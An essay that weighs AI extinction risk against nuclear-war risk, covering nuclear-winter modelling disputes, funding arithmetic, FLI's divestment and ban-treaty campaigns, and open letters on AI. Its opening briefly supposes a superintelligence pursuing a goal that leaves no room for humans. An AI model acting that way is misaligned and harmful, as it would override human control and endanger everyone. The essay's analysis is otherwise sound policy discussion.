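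A nuclear war stops when the combatants surrender or run out of missiles, and no one then hunts down the survivors on remote islands. People who fear superintelligence think it might keep pursuing a goal that leaves no room for humans anywhere. That would explain why the forecasters thought an AI catastrophe was more likely to kill everyone, but it also means that the AI estimate depends on a kind of machine that no one has built.

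### From burning cities to famine

Nuclear specialists' and superforecasters' risk estimates differed by only a factor of two for catastrophe but by more than a factor of seven for extinction. FRI suggests that the two groups may have disagreed less about the chance of war than about nuclear winter, most deaths from which would come through a long chain of causes.

The heat of a nuclear explosion can ignite materials kilometres away. The blast then knocks buildings down, which puts out some fires and starts others. If there is enough fuel, separate fires may merge into a firestorm, which sends up a powerful column of hot air. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered, found large gaps in what scientists know about these fires. They have poor data on how much there is to burn in a modern city, and they do not know how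 rubble burns compared with standing buildings. Earlier urban fires may be poor guides because building materials and safety standards have changed.

The fires produce soot, and its most important ingredient is black carbon because it absorbs sunlight. How much black carbon a burning city would give off and how high it would rise are both very uncertain. The height matters at least as much as the amount, because rain and other processes remove smoke from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, while soot in the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years and spread around the world. Sunlight also warms the soot and the air around it, which can make the soot rise further.

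Once enough soot is in the stratosphere, less sunlight reaches the ground. The land cools quickly and rainfall changes within about two weeks. The oceans cool more slowly and might stay cold for decades after the smoke has gone. The National Academies consider scientists' understanding of the climate system relatively good, and certainly better than their understanding of how cities would burn or how societies would respond.

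In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production due to climate disruption from nuclear war soot injection*, Xia and colleagues (2022) used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many calories each country would have left after six different amounts of soot entered the stratosphere. They assumed that international food trade would stop and that people would use up stored food in the first year. They then estimated how many people would have nothing to eat by the end of the second year if everyone else received just enough to survive.

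In the smallest war modelled, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each, about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The explosions kill about 27 million people, and another 255 million end up without food. In the largest, the United States, Russia and their allies use 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each, which put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. The explosions kill about 360 million people, and more than 5 billion end up without food.

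The paper's best-known claim about South Asia, that a war there could kill more than 2 billion people, comes from scenarios with at least 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each. Most Indian and Pakistani warheads are probably less powerful than that. Xia and colleagues also left out some ways people might adapt, such as switching to hardier crops or growing food in greenhouses. But a country in chaos might distribute its food far less efficiently than they assumed.

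Xia and colleagues began with soot that was already in the stratosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, had questioned that starting point in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018). They modelled the fires from the same war of 100 small weapons in much more detail, using a suburb of Atlanta as the target. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but only about 0.2 million tonnes reached the stratosphere, roughly one twenty-fifth of the amount in the smallest case used by Xia and colleagues. The resulting cooling was between zero and half a degree Celsius, mostly near the poles. Earlier models by Alan Robock, Brian Toon and their colleagues had shown cooling of one to two degrees for three to ten years.

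Robock, Toon and a colleague replied in 2019 that the simulated fire had never become a firestorm because an Atlanta suburb has much less to burn than a dense South Asian city. Reisner and colleagues responded with further simulations that used more fuel, and still found too little soot at high altitude for serious global cooling. Wagman and colleagues work at Livermore, the other main American weapons-design laboratory. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange Using a Multiscale Atmospheric Modeling Approach* (2020), they found that the result depended heavily on how much fuel there was in a given area. With enough fuel, smoke would block sunlight for years, though for fewer years than Robock and Toon had predicted.

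Each side has accused the other of having an ulterior motive. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) notes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe effects, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly questioned them. He thinks this is partly because a severe nuclear winter would undermine plans for a first strike. If the smoke from an enemy's cities would starve the attacker too, even a completely successful strike would be suicidal. Some tournament forecasters, conversely, suspected that arms-control campaigners had produced most of the frightening research. Both suspicions may be fair, but they are not evidence of how much fuel there is to burn in a city such as Lahore.

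The National Academies did not settle the dispute. Their committee did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It proposed four wars for other researchers to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 detonations, assuming countries would use about half their weapons and keep the rest in reserve. The largest is less than half the size of the largest war in the study by Xia and colleagues. According to Ross, the committee found broad agreement that a lot of soot in the stratosphere would cause substantial cooling, but conflicting evidence on whether that much soot would get there. It recommended that research groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results. A United Nations scientific panel is expected to report on the wider effects of nuclear war in 2027.

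For now, a famine that kills billions seems a real possibility after a large nuclear war, but much more doubtful after a war with 100 small weapons. This uncertainty about how deadly a war would be doesn't directly affect how likely one is, though leaders who believe in nuclear winter may be more reluctant to start one.

### Whether anyone would be left

Many people survive in even the more frightening models. 80,000 Hours examines the ways a nuclear war might kill everyone and finds each unlikely. An 800-kiloton weapon, a common size in Russia's missile force, would kill nearly everyone within about 2.5 kilometres, an area of roughly 20 square kilometres. The world's towns and cities cover about 3.5 million square kilometres, so it would take about 175,000 such weapons to destroy them all. Their total explosive power would be about nine times that of all the world's arsenals at their peak.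 The deadliest fallout would be local, and much of the southern hemisphere would receive little of it.

Nuclear winter is the more plausible route to extinction, but even in the largest case studied by Xia and colleagues, roughly a billion people would still have food. Australia and New Zealand do comparatively well because the surrounding sea moderates the cooling and they grow crops that can tolerate it. They might still struggle, since New Zealand imports all its refined fuel and modern farms run on diesel. But even if only one person in a thousand survived, about 8 million people would remain, spread over many places. One of the scientists behind the 2007 nuclear-winter models estimated a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 that 150 million tonnes of soot would kill everyone. That estimate assumes a war large enough to produce that much soot, so the overall chance of extinction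 from such a war is lower, because the war may never happen.

People who think that nuclear war is a larger existential risk therefore usually point to what might happen to the survivors. *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk*, a 2022 post on an effective altruism forum, separates the direct path, in which nuclear winter kills almost everyone, from several indirect ones. A war might permanently change which countries hold power, or frightened governments might develop biological weapons or AI with less care. These indirect harms would not require thousands of warheads. The post suggests that ten detonations over cities, or 400 over missile silos, could be enough to seriously disrupt world politics.

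The survivors might also fail to rebuild, or might rebuild under a totalitarian government that nobody could remove. Ruhl lists both among the possibilities that researchers can do little more than speculate about. A society that had lost its hospitals and laboratories would be less able to cope with the next pandemic.

A nuclear war could also reduce later risks. 80,000 Hours points out that the survivors might become more careful, and that slower technological progress might give them more time to deal with new dangers. It guesses that the indirect routes to an existential catastrophe are no more likely than the direct ones, so including them would at most double its estimate. The larger estimates are also guesses. The extinction estimate shouldn't be treated as the whole risk, because it leaves out the indirect routes, but those routes give little support for any particular higher number.

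### Where the next dollar does most good

None of these probabilities says directly which cause deserves more money. Let *a* be the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over some period, and *n* the chance of one from nuclear war. If the two are independent, the chance of escaping both is:

(1 − *a*)(1 − *n*)

If, for illustration, the AI risk *a* is 10% and the nuclear risk *n* is 0.1%, the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.999, or 89.91%. Cutting the AI risk by a tenth, to 9%, raises survival to 90.909%, a gain of 0.999 percentage points. Cutting the nuclear risk by a tenth, to 0.09%, raises it to 89.919%, a gain of 0.009 points. The same proportional cut therefore raises survival 111 times as much for AI as for nuclear weapons.

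The general formula for this ratio is [*a*/(1 − *a*)] ÷ [*n*/(1 − *n*)]. It compares the size of the two problems and leaves out the cost of reducing them, which nobody knows. If cutting the AI risk by a tenth cost $11.1 billion and cutting the nuclear risk by a tenth cost $100 million, a dollar would do as much good in either field. If the nuclear reduction cost less than $100 million, nuclear work would be the better use of money.

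How much other people are already spending also matters. The first few million dollars in a field can pay for the most promising work, and later money goes to less promising work. The good done by the next dollar, called its marginal value, is therefore usually less than the average. Suppose, for simplicity, that each doubling of spending on either risk cuts that risk by the same fraction. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to the size of the risk divided by the amount already being spent on it.

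The table applies this rule to several pairs of illustrative inputs. The next dollar does more good in AI risk if the number is above 1, and in nuclear risk if it is below 1.

| Illustrative inputs | *a* | *n* | Equal spending on both | 10 times as much on AI | 100 times as much on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's two figures | 10% | 0.1% | 111 | 11 | 1.1 |
| Ord on AI, 80,000 Hours on nuclear | 10% | 0.01% | 1,111 | 111 | 11 |
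| Ord's figures plus indirect harm from war | 10% | 0.6% | 18 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Specialists, 2022 | 3% | 0.55% | 6 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

The third row adds a 10% chance of a large war this century and a 5% chance that such a war would ruin humanity's future indirectly. Together, these assumptions raise the nuclear risk sixfold. Under the superforecasters' figures, the next dollar is better spent on nuclear work once the world spends more than about five times as much on AI risk as on nuclear risk. Under Ord's figures, that ratio would have to exceed a hundred.

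Uncertainty about the figures is a weaker reason for splitting money between the two risks than it may seem. If someone gives equal credence to Ord's 10% for AI and the superforecasters' 0.38%, their average estimate is 5.19%. With nuclear risk at 0.1%, cutting AI risk by a given proportion would still reduce total risk about 52 times as much as cutting nuclear risk by the same proportion. Being half persuaded by a high estimate only about halves the ratio, so people who want to maximise humanity's chance of survival would still put AI far ahead.

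Diminishing returns are a better reason to work on both risks. The world should divide its money between them, because otherwise cheap and useful nuclear projects would go unfunded. A small organisation hardly changes the total in either field, so in principle it should put everything into whichever has the better next project. In practice, its own projects also have diminishing returns. A second open letter on AI in the same month will probably achieve less than the first, and the staff who wrote it may know people in nuclear policy whom no AI group could reach. Some opportunities are also brief, such as the few months in 2017 when governments were negotiating the ban treaty. An organisation that thinks AI is the greater risk could reasonably take such an opportunity if it was cheap, but this would not justify equal budgets for the two causes.

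The other good reason is moral. *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk* gives some weight, though not much, to the view that only people alive now and in the near future matter, and says nuclear risk could plausibly be among the top priorities if that view is right. The main concern would then be the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity or more. In 2022, the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause such a disaster, while the specialists thought AI was more likely to.

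## The campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did most of its campaigning for a nuclear ban in 2016 and 2017. It started with the pension fund of its home city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, then turned to the treaty negotiations at the United Nations. Both efforts aimed to stigmatise nuclear weapons, making them socially unacceptable so that financiers, allies and governments would withdraw their support.

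### The Cambridge pension fund

FLI began by checking where the city invested its employees' pensions. Lucas Perry (2016) reported in *Cambridge Divests $1 Billion From Nukes Following Grassroots Campaign* that the holdings included Honeywell International, which he linked to the Trident II submarine missile. Perry, a philosophy student who led the project, and FLI's Max Tegmark met the mayor, Denise Simmons, in January 2016 and worked with her office on a resolution. FLI also produced a 207-page report on the city's investments and possible replacements for them, using data on weapons producers from the Dutch project Don't Bank on the Bomb.

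On 21 March, after about an hour of public testimony, the city council passed the resolution unanimously. Simmons announced it at a conference at MIT in April. Tegmark wrote in *Hawking Says ‘Don’t Bank on the Bomb’* (2016) that the council had decided to divest its billion-dollar pension fund from nuclear weapons production. The US Conference of Mayors later praised Cambridge in much the same words (Future of Life Institute, *U.S. Conference of Mayors Supports Cambridge Nuclear Divestment*).

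In the full text, published by Don't Bank on the Bomb, the council opposes such investments and asks the city manager to organise a public forum and work with the pension board "to ensure divestment". The board controlled the money, and the council had not sold anything. Below his headline, Perry wrote that the council was "recommending" divestment.

Tegmark and Perry presented their case to the board that September, and NuclearBan.US's *Agenda Item #11* reproduces the minutes. Tegmark had found that only about 2% of the holdings were a problem, or about $20 million in a $1 billion fund. The largest of these was Lockheed Martin. The chairman replied that the board had a duty to maximise returns for its members and could not tell its fund managers which shares to buy. Another participant worried that other groups would ask for exclusions too, and preferred a clear ban from the state legislature,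 like the one on tobacco. Tegmark said he would accept a gradual approach. The minutes contain no vote to divest.

The same meeting showed how hard it is to find an investment free of nuclear weapons. In April Tegmark had listed Neuberger among firms offering socially responsible funds, but by September his own analysis showed that Neuberger's fund held shares in companies that work on nuclear weapons.

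The city scheduled the public forum for January 2018, nearly two years after the vote. The City of Cambridge's programme (2018) lists Perry as a speaker on how people could divest their own savings. Campaigners also wanted the state government to divest. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to the divestment of state pension funds* (2021) would have applied to state pensions, but in September 2022 it went into a study order, which usually means that a bill goes no further. Campaigners were still asking the state to divest in Massachusetts Peace Action's *Massachusetts Should Divest from Armageddon* (2025).

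Campaigns to divest from fossil fuels ran into the same obstacle. When the nearby city of Somerville wanted its pension fund to drop fossil fuels, it had to ask the legislature for permission. Lawmakers shelved the request because they feared dozens more like it, according to Canary Media's *Massachusetts bill would free local retirement systems to divest from fossil fuels*.

Even a complete sale would have cost the weapons makers very little. FLI put planned American spending on new nuclear weapons at $4 million an hour for 30 years, so $20 million would cover about five hours. When a shareholder sells, someone else buys the shares, and the company loses no money directly. Tegmark seems to have understood this, since he told the board that a major benefit of divestment was the stigma it attached to the companies. A unanimous vote and a ceremony at MIT could create some stigma without any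 sale, but campaigners who cite Cambridge as a billion-dollar divestment exaggerate.

### The scientists' letter

FLI's three-paragraph letter to the United Nations opens with the argument that scientists bear a special responsibility for nuclear weapons because scientists invented them. It then describes the weapons' effects, including nuclear winter, fallout and the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion, which could destroy power grids and electronics across a continent. After a paragraph on accidents and oversized arsenals, the signatories support a ban that would stigmatise nuclear weapons "like biological and chemical weapons", and urge their own governments to support it too. They do not propose a timetable, a limit on warheads or a way to check that states comply.

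Anyone who studied or worked in science, social science or engineering could sign. Stephen Hawking and Peter Higgs were among the best-known signatories. William Perry had been US defense secretary from 1994 to 1997, and his signature probably impressed officials more than a physicist's would. Martin Rees, a founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also signed, according to The Conversation.

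Published counts of the open letter's signatories vary. The Conversation gives 23 Nobel laureates, Conn's announcement gives 28, and Tegmark's article for Scientific American gives 30. Conn (2017) reported in *Support Grows for UN Nuclear Weapons Ban* that the total had passed 3,700 by June 2017, and the Future of Life Institute's *UN Ban on Nuclear Weapons Open Letter* (2018) gives 3,789.

On 27 March 2017, the day the talks opened, FLI handed the letter to Elayne Whyte Gómez, the Costa Rican diplomat who chaired the negotiations, in the General Assembly Hall. Ireland's ambassador, David Donoghue, said that the letter left no one in doubt about the damage nuclear weapons would do, and called scientists "vital partners", according to Futurism's *3,000 of the World’s Smartest Minds Have Come Together*. But Ireland was already promoting a ban, so his praise is not evidence that the letter changed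 any government's position.

The letter could not have started the negotiations, because 123 countries had voted to pursue them in October 2016 and the General Assembly had set up the conference in a resolution of 23 December (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Draft Treaty to Prohibit Nuclear Weapons adopted by 122 Countries*, 2017). The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) had worked for the ban from the beginning and had brought together 450 organisations from more than 100 countries. It won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its part in securing the treaty (Beyond Nuclear, *Majority of the world now signed on to TPNW*).

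Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had more moral authority than any scientist. By June 2017 their petition had almost 3 million signatures, several hundred times as many as FLI's letter. Setsuko Thurlow, who saw the bombing of Hiroshima at 13, was still speaking for affected communities when the treaty's members met in 2026.

Governments had to do the rest, and the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, in a passage quoted by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, credits diplomats who liked the idea "and went home to change their government's positions". Given this head start, the treaty would very probably have passed without FLI. The letter added the endorsement of famous scientists and some press coverage, which may have been worthwhile for so little effort. FLI's next letter on nuclear weapons, in 2022, was about escalation.

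### What the treaty prohibits

States that join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, make, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons. The treaty, whose text appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), also forbids them to transfer or receive the weapons or control over them. They may not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, let another country station them on their territory, or help anyone else do what the treaty prohibits.

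The ban on threats is the most radical part, because deterrence is a threat to use nuclear weapons. A country that kept a few warheads and promised never to strike first would still violate the treaty. The ban on stationing matters to countries that have no nuclear weapons of their own but host American or Russian ones.

The treaty also requires its members to help victims of nuclear use and testing and to clean up contaminated places. In Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026), the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a unique feature of the treaty. A nuclear-armed state can join and then destroy its arsenal, according to a summary of the Washington Post's *The U.N. just passed a treaty outlawing nuclear weapons. That actually matters* (2017). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations.

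The conference adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore was the only state to abstain (UN News Centre, *UN conference adopts treaty banning nuclear weapons*, 2017). The treaty needed 50 ratifications to take effect, and it entered into force on 22 January 2021.

By 30 November 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and 26 signatories that had not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Supporters call this a majority of the world's countries, which is true only if those signatories are counted. The parties alone make up about 38% of the 197 or so states that could join. Membership has also grown slowly. Ghana became the 74th party in September 2025, and The Simons Foundation's *100 states have now signed, ratified, or acceded to the Treaty* reported Tonga as the 75th.

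### From a ban to smaller arsenals

Nobody in the campaign expected the nuclear powers to disarm because other countries had told them to. Writing in Scientific American, Tegmark accepted that a ban would not make them give up their weapons "the next morning". His explanation of how it would help, combined with what other campaigners said about money and alliances, goes roughly like this:

1. Most of the world's states prohibit nuclear weapons.
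2. The prohibition creates a stigma that spreads to countries outside the treaty.
3. Investors and allied governments withdraw their support.
4. The nuclear-armed states respond by cutting their arsenals to the minimum they need for deterrence.

Prohibition is the easiest step to confirm because the treaty is in force, but the treaty binds only its members, none of which has nuclear weapons. Nearly all of them had already promised not to acquire any when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* supports the view that the treaty strengthens the norm against nuclear weapons, but says that it will not eliminate any by itself.

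Tegmark's main example of stigmatisation was the 1997 treaty banning landmines. The United States never joined it, yet in 2014 the Pentagon announced that it would stop using landmines outside the Korean peninsula. Tegmark wrote that leading arms manufacturers had halved production and that only one manufacturer, in South Korea, was left in the global market. If he was right, the treaty changed the behaviour of governments and companies it did not legally bind.

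Landmines are a weak precedent, however, because armies can make do with other weapons, while governments that rely on nuclear deterrence do not think they have a substitute. Even the stigma against landmines has proved fragile when countries feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty, citing the danger from Russia.

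There is little direct evidence of a growing nuclear stigma in the countries that matter most. Sanders-Zakre and Shelden argue in *One Year In* (2026) that the ban treaty is strengthening the norm against nuclear weapons, but both work for ICAN, and they mainly cite the number of states that have joined or signed. Nakamitsu said in November 2026 that nuclear weapons were becoming more prominent in security doctrines and political rhetoric. A stigma might be growing among the public while governments move the other way, but testing this would require measuring public opinion over time.

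The evidence on finance is mixed. Susi Snyder of Don't Bank on the Bomb hoped the treaty would ban financing, but it does not mention investment, so whether financing is banned depends on how states interpret the ban on assistance. She counted more than 50 large European institutions that had limited such investments by April 2016, but the treaty cannot have caused those limits because it did not exist until more than a year later.

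Later examples are harder to assess. Physicians for Social Responsibility's *Nuclear Weapon Divestment* credits New York City with divesting nearly $500 million of pension money in December 2021, almost a year after the treaty took effect. As the Cambridge example suggests, this could mean that shares were sold or that a council asked for a sale. In Philadelphia, the council passed a resolution urging its pension board to divest, according to People's World's *Philadelphia City Council passes resolution calling for divestment from nuclear weapons*.

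Having fewer investors would not necessarily slow weapons production. Tegmark attributed the decline of landmine production to "investor pressure and dwindling demand", and the effects of the two are hard to separate. A company that builds nuclear missiles sells mainly to its own government, under contract. While the government keeps ordering, other investors have good reason to buy any shares a pension fund sells.

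Allied governments could disrupt nuclear policy more than investors could, for example by refusing to host the weapons. Most of America's allies stayed away from the treaty negotiations. The Netherlands, a NATO member, took part but cast the only vote against the treaty, and no NATO country has joined it. Some of Russia's allies have been more willing. Kazakhstan is a party, and Kyrgyzstan signed in September 2025, as The Astana Times' *UN Nuclear Ban Treaty Gets Majority of States on Board* reported. Neither country hosts nuclear weapons, so Russia gave up nothing when they signed.

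Tegmark compared the last step, pressure on the nuclear-armed states, to the end of apartheid. South Africa's white minority gave up power because the majority forced it to, and he thought the world's non-nuclear majority could likewise force nine governments to give up their weapons. South Africa is also the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them, which makes the example attractive. But the apartheid government depended on foreign trade and faced mass resistance at home, while the United States, Russia and China are far less exposed to pressure from the countries that have joined the ban.

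The world's total of warheads has fallen by roughly a fifth since 2016 because the United States and Russia have dismantled old weapons. There is no good evidence that the ban treaty has removed any warhead so far.

Tegmark's goal was also more modest than the treaty's. He argued that nuclear winter had turned mutually assured destruction into "self-assured destruction", and that smaller arsenals could still deter an attack without threatening the whole world. This is a sensible aim, but a state that achieved it would still be breaking the treaty. The arsenals would also have to be very small, since Xia and colleagues estimated from their models that even 250 weapons could cause a famine that killed billions.

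### Objections to the ban

The most common complaint about the treaty is that no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The nuclear powers and their allies called it irrelevant when it passed (Sanders-Zakre, 2017, *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted*). Supporters reply that they always meant to establish the norm first and persuade the nuclear powers later. ICAN's director at the time, Beatrice Fihn, expected those countries to follow "even if it doesn't happen right away". Nine years is a short time to change a policy that governments have held since the 1940s, so their refusal does not refute her. But the reply would be stronger if supporters said what they expect to see by, say, 2035, because without such a test no amount of delay could count against the treaty.

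Critics also worry that the pressure will fall mainly on democracies. Campaigners can lobby a council in Massachusetts, publish a fund's investments and embarrass a bank, but they have no comparable way to influence Russia, China or North Korea. All the divestment cases described above come from the United States and Europe. If the campaign worked only there, democratic governments might cut their arsenals while their rivals kept theirs.

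Conn replies that the ban does not require anyone to disarm alone. Tegmark expected countries to start by giving up weapons they did not need for deterrence. When Conn asked the Princeton physicist Zia Mian about North Korea, he said it had 10 nuclear weapons and the United States had 7,000. Conn reports that the Pentagon had suggested 300 were enough for deterrence. If so, the United States could have given up about 96% of its arsenal and still had 30 times as many weapons as North Korea.

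Those numbers date from 2017, and Russia was always the harder case. An American government that cut to 300 while Russia kept more than 4,000 would have to be confident that enough of its weapons could survive a first strike. Submarines make that plausible, but American allies might still lose faith in US protection. The argument therefore justifies some unilateral cuts but doesn't show how far they could safely go.

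ICAN's current director, Melissa Parke, rejects the idea that democracies are safer owners of nuclear weapons. She told the treaty's review conference that there is "no such thing as the responsible management of a genocidal capability". Her point is strongest for accidents, since a faulty radar can mislead an elected president as easily as a dictator. It is weaker for deliberate threats, which depend on who holds the weapons and what they want.

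The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* reports that opponents also call the ban divisive and say it could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries frustrated with the lack of disarmament might put their effort into the ban, which the nuclear powers ignore, and in time lose interest in the older treaty, where both sides still meet. Supporters answer that the two treaties complement each other. Lisbeth Gronlund, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Conn that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had succeeded in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons but had failed to make their owners disarm. She supported the ban because it would press them to do what they had already agreed to.

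The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences give the critics little support. These conferences need unanimous agreement, and last reached it in 2010, according to Jiji Press's *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The 2015 conference failed two years before the ban treaty existed. In 2022 Russia blocked agreement because of references to the war in Ukraine and the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. The 2026 conference ended without agreement on 22 May after four weeks, a deadlock that Goodman attributes to Iran in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026).

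Washington accused Iran of refusing to let inspectors into nuclear sites that the United States and Israel had bombed in 2025, while Iran accused Washington of obstructing the talks. To win wider support, the negotiators removed references to North Korea's weapons and to Iran's failure to meet its obligations, but they still could not agree. Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus* does not mention the ban treaty as a cause of the failure.

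Six months after chairing that conference, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet spoke at the ban treaty's first review conference and asked its members to recruit more states, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. At least one government evidently sees no conflict in working on both treaties. The ban could still do slower harm, such as eroding trust between the nuclear powers and other states, but much of that distrust existed before the ban and helped produce it.

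The most serious objection to a ban is that a world without nuclear weapons might have more large conventional wars. Great powers have avoided fighting one another directly since 1945, and deterrence may be part of the reason. Without nuclear weapons, a leader might risk a war that now seems suicidal. The countries involved would also still know how to build the weapons, and might race to rebuild them once a war began.

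Supporters mostly reply that relying on deterrence forever is more dangerous. Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African president of the ban treaty's review conference, said the idea that nuclear weapons could be kept forever and never used "defies credibility". Tegmark called the belief that nuclear weapons keep their owners safe "just a myth". He did not show this, and his own plan to keep enough weapons for deterrence suggests he thought they gave some protection.

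The disagreement depends on how much abolition would lower the risk of nuclear war and how much it would raise the risk of conventional war, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose abolition removed a 0.5% yearly chance of a nuclear war that would kill a billion people. It would save 5 million lives a year on average. To cancel that benefit, abolition would have to add more than 8 percentage points to the yearly chance of a conventional war that killed 60 million people, about as many as the lower estimates for the Second World War. That would be an enormous increase. If the chance of nuclear war were only 0.05%, an increase of about 0.8 points would be enough, which is easier to imagine.

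Someone who cares mainly about human extinction would accept a larger increase in conventional war, because such a war would be very unlikely to end humanity. This may explain why the objection matters less to an organisation like FLI than to a government responsible for protecting people now. The calculation also assumes that abolition is complete and lasting. A return to small arsenals, as Tegmark proposed, would keep some of the deterrent and some of the danger.

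### After New START

While the ban treaty was gaining members, the older system of limits on American and Russian weapons was ending. Under New START, each country could deploy no more than 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads and could inspect the other's bases. In July 2025, *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), a statement by Nobel laureates and nuclear experts in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called on both governments to begin negotiating a successor immediately. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, leaving the two countries with no binding limits on their long-range nuclear arsenals for the first time since 1972.

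An early draft at the Non-Proliferation Treaty review in May also called on them to negotiate. Diplomats removed that passage while seeking a compromise, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). By September, Kimball was complaining in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the Trump administration had promised a new era of arms control but had not engaged constructively with Russia or China.

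Supporters of the ban take this as a reason to work harder. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, told reporters that rising tension and weaker arms control made the elimination of nuclear weapons "more urgent than ever before". He may be right about the danger, but that does not make the ban more effective. New START limited American and Russian warheads because both countries had agreed to it and could check on each other. Neither has joined the ban treaty. Its members can recruit new states and help the victims of past tests, but they cannot set or verify a limit on American or Russian missiles.

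## Campaign methods and precedents shared by the two causes

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published two open letters about AI before it took up the nuclear ban treaty. In January 2015, at a conference in Puerto Rico, it circulated a letter calling for more research on how to make AI safe and beneficial. That July, AI and robotics researchers signed a second letter, calling for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Stephen Hawking signed both, as well as the 2017 nuclear letter. Although FLI used open letters for AI first, physicists had been warning the public about the bomb for decades before AI researchers did anything similar.

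### Scientists' letters

The usual model for campaigns on both causes is the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. Bertrand Russell drafted it, Albert Einstein signed it a week before he died, and Russell presented it to reporters in London on 9 July 1955. Nine of the eleven signatories had Nobel prizes. The signatories wrote as members of a species that might die out rather than as citizens of one side in the Cold War. They asked governments to admit publicly that a world war could no longer serve their purposes.

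The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955 called for scientists to meet and assess the danger, which led to the first Pugwash conference two years later. The Pugwash conferences gave Soviet and Western scientists a private channel for discussing arms control. This channel is easier to trace to the manifesto than any change in government policy is.

The 1955 Russell–Einstein Manifesto was only loosely a case of scientists warning about their own invention, as people often describe such letters. Joseph Rotblat, who signed it, had worked on the wartime bomb project, but Russell was a philosopher, and Einstein's main contribution to the bomb was a 1939 letter alerting President Roosevelt that one might be possible. The description fits some of the AI letters better, since Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who signed FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence, did much of the research behind modern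 AI.

A scientist's signature helps a campaign partly because the scientist understands the danger. By 1955 the United States had tested hydrogen bombs, so a physicist could describe their effects from measurements. Hinton knows how neural networks learn, but that knowledge is less useful for predicting what a superintelligence would do.

A signature is also more persuasive when the signatory seems to be arguing against their own interest. It was less clear that signatories were doing this in 2023, when FLI called for a pause in AI training. The first signatories included the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture (Fortune, 2023). Elon Musk also signed, and later founded the AI company xAI. A company that is behind its competitors has an obvious reason to want the leaders to stop, although that doesn't make it wrong about the danger.

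FLI has since sought signatures from well beyond science. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported that the 2025 statement had more than 700 signatories at its release, including Prince Harry, Richard Branson and Steve Bannon. A few came from the nuclear field, including ICAN's former director, Beatrice Fihn. An FLI newsletter also lists Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

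FLI prepared its next text, the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, without the industry. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which relays reporting by The Verge, describes a meeting of about 90 political and community leaders at a New Orleans hotel that January. Technology executives had attended FLI's 2017 conference at Asilomar, but FLI did not invite them this time because it thought companies had dominated earlier discussions. The backers listed in Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* include teachers' and actors' unions, religious groups, the progressive group Public Citizen, and the conservative media figures Bannon and Glenn Beck. Such a list suggests to politicians that voters in both parties care about the danger, though it is little evidence of whether the danger is real.

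The nuclear movement had broadened in a similar way. In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to demand an end to the arms race. No protest over AI has come close to that size. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported that hundreds of people marched in London in November 2026. The Center for AI Safety has used online video to try to reach a larger public. Its pledge, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. The video creators who promote the pledge claim more than 300 million subscribers.

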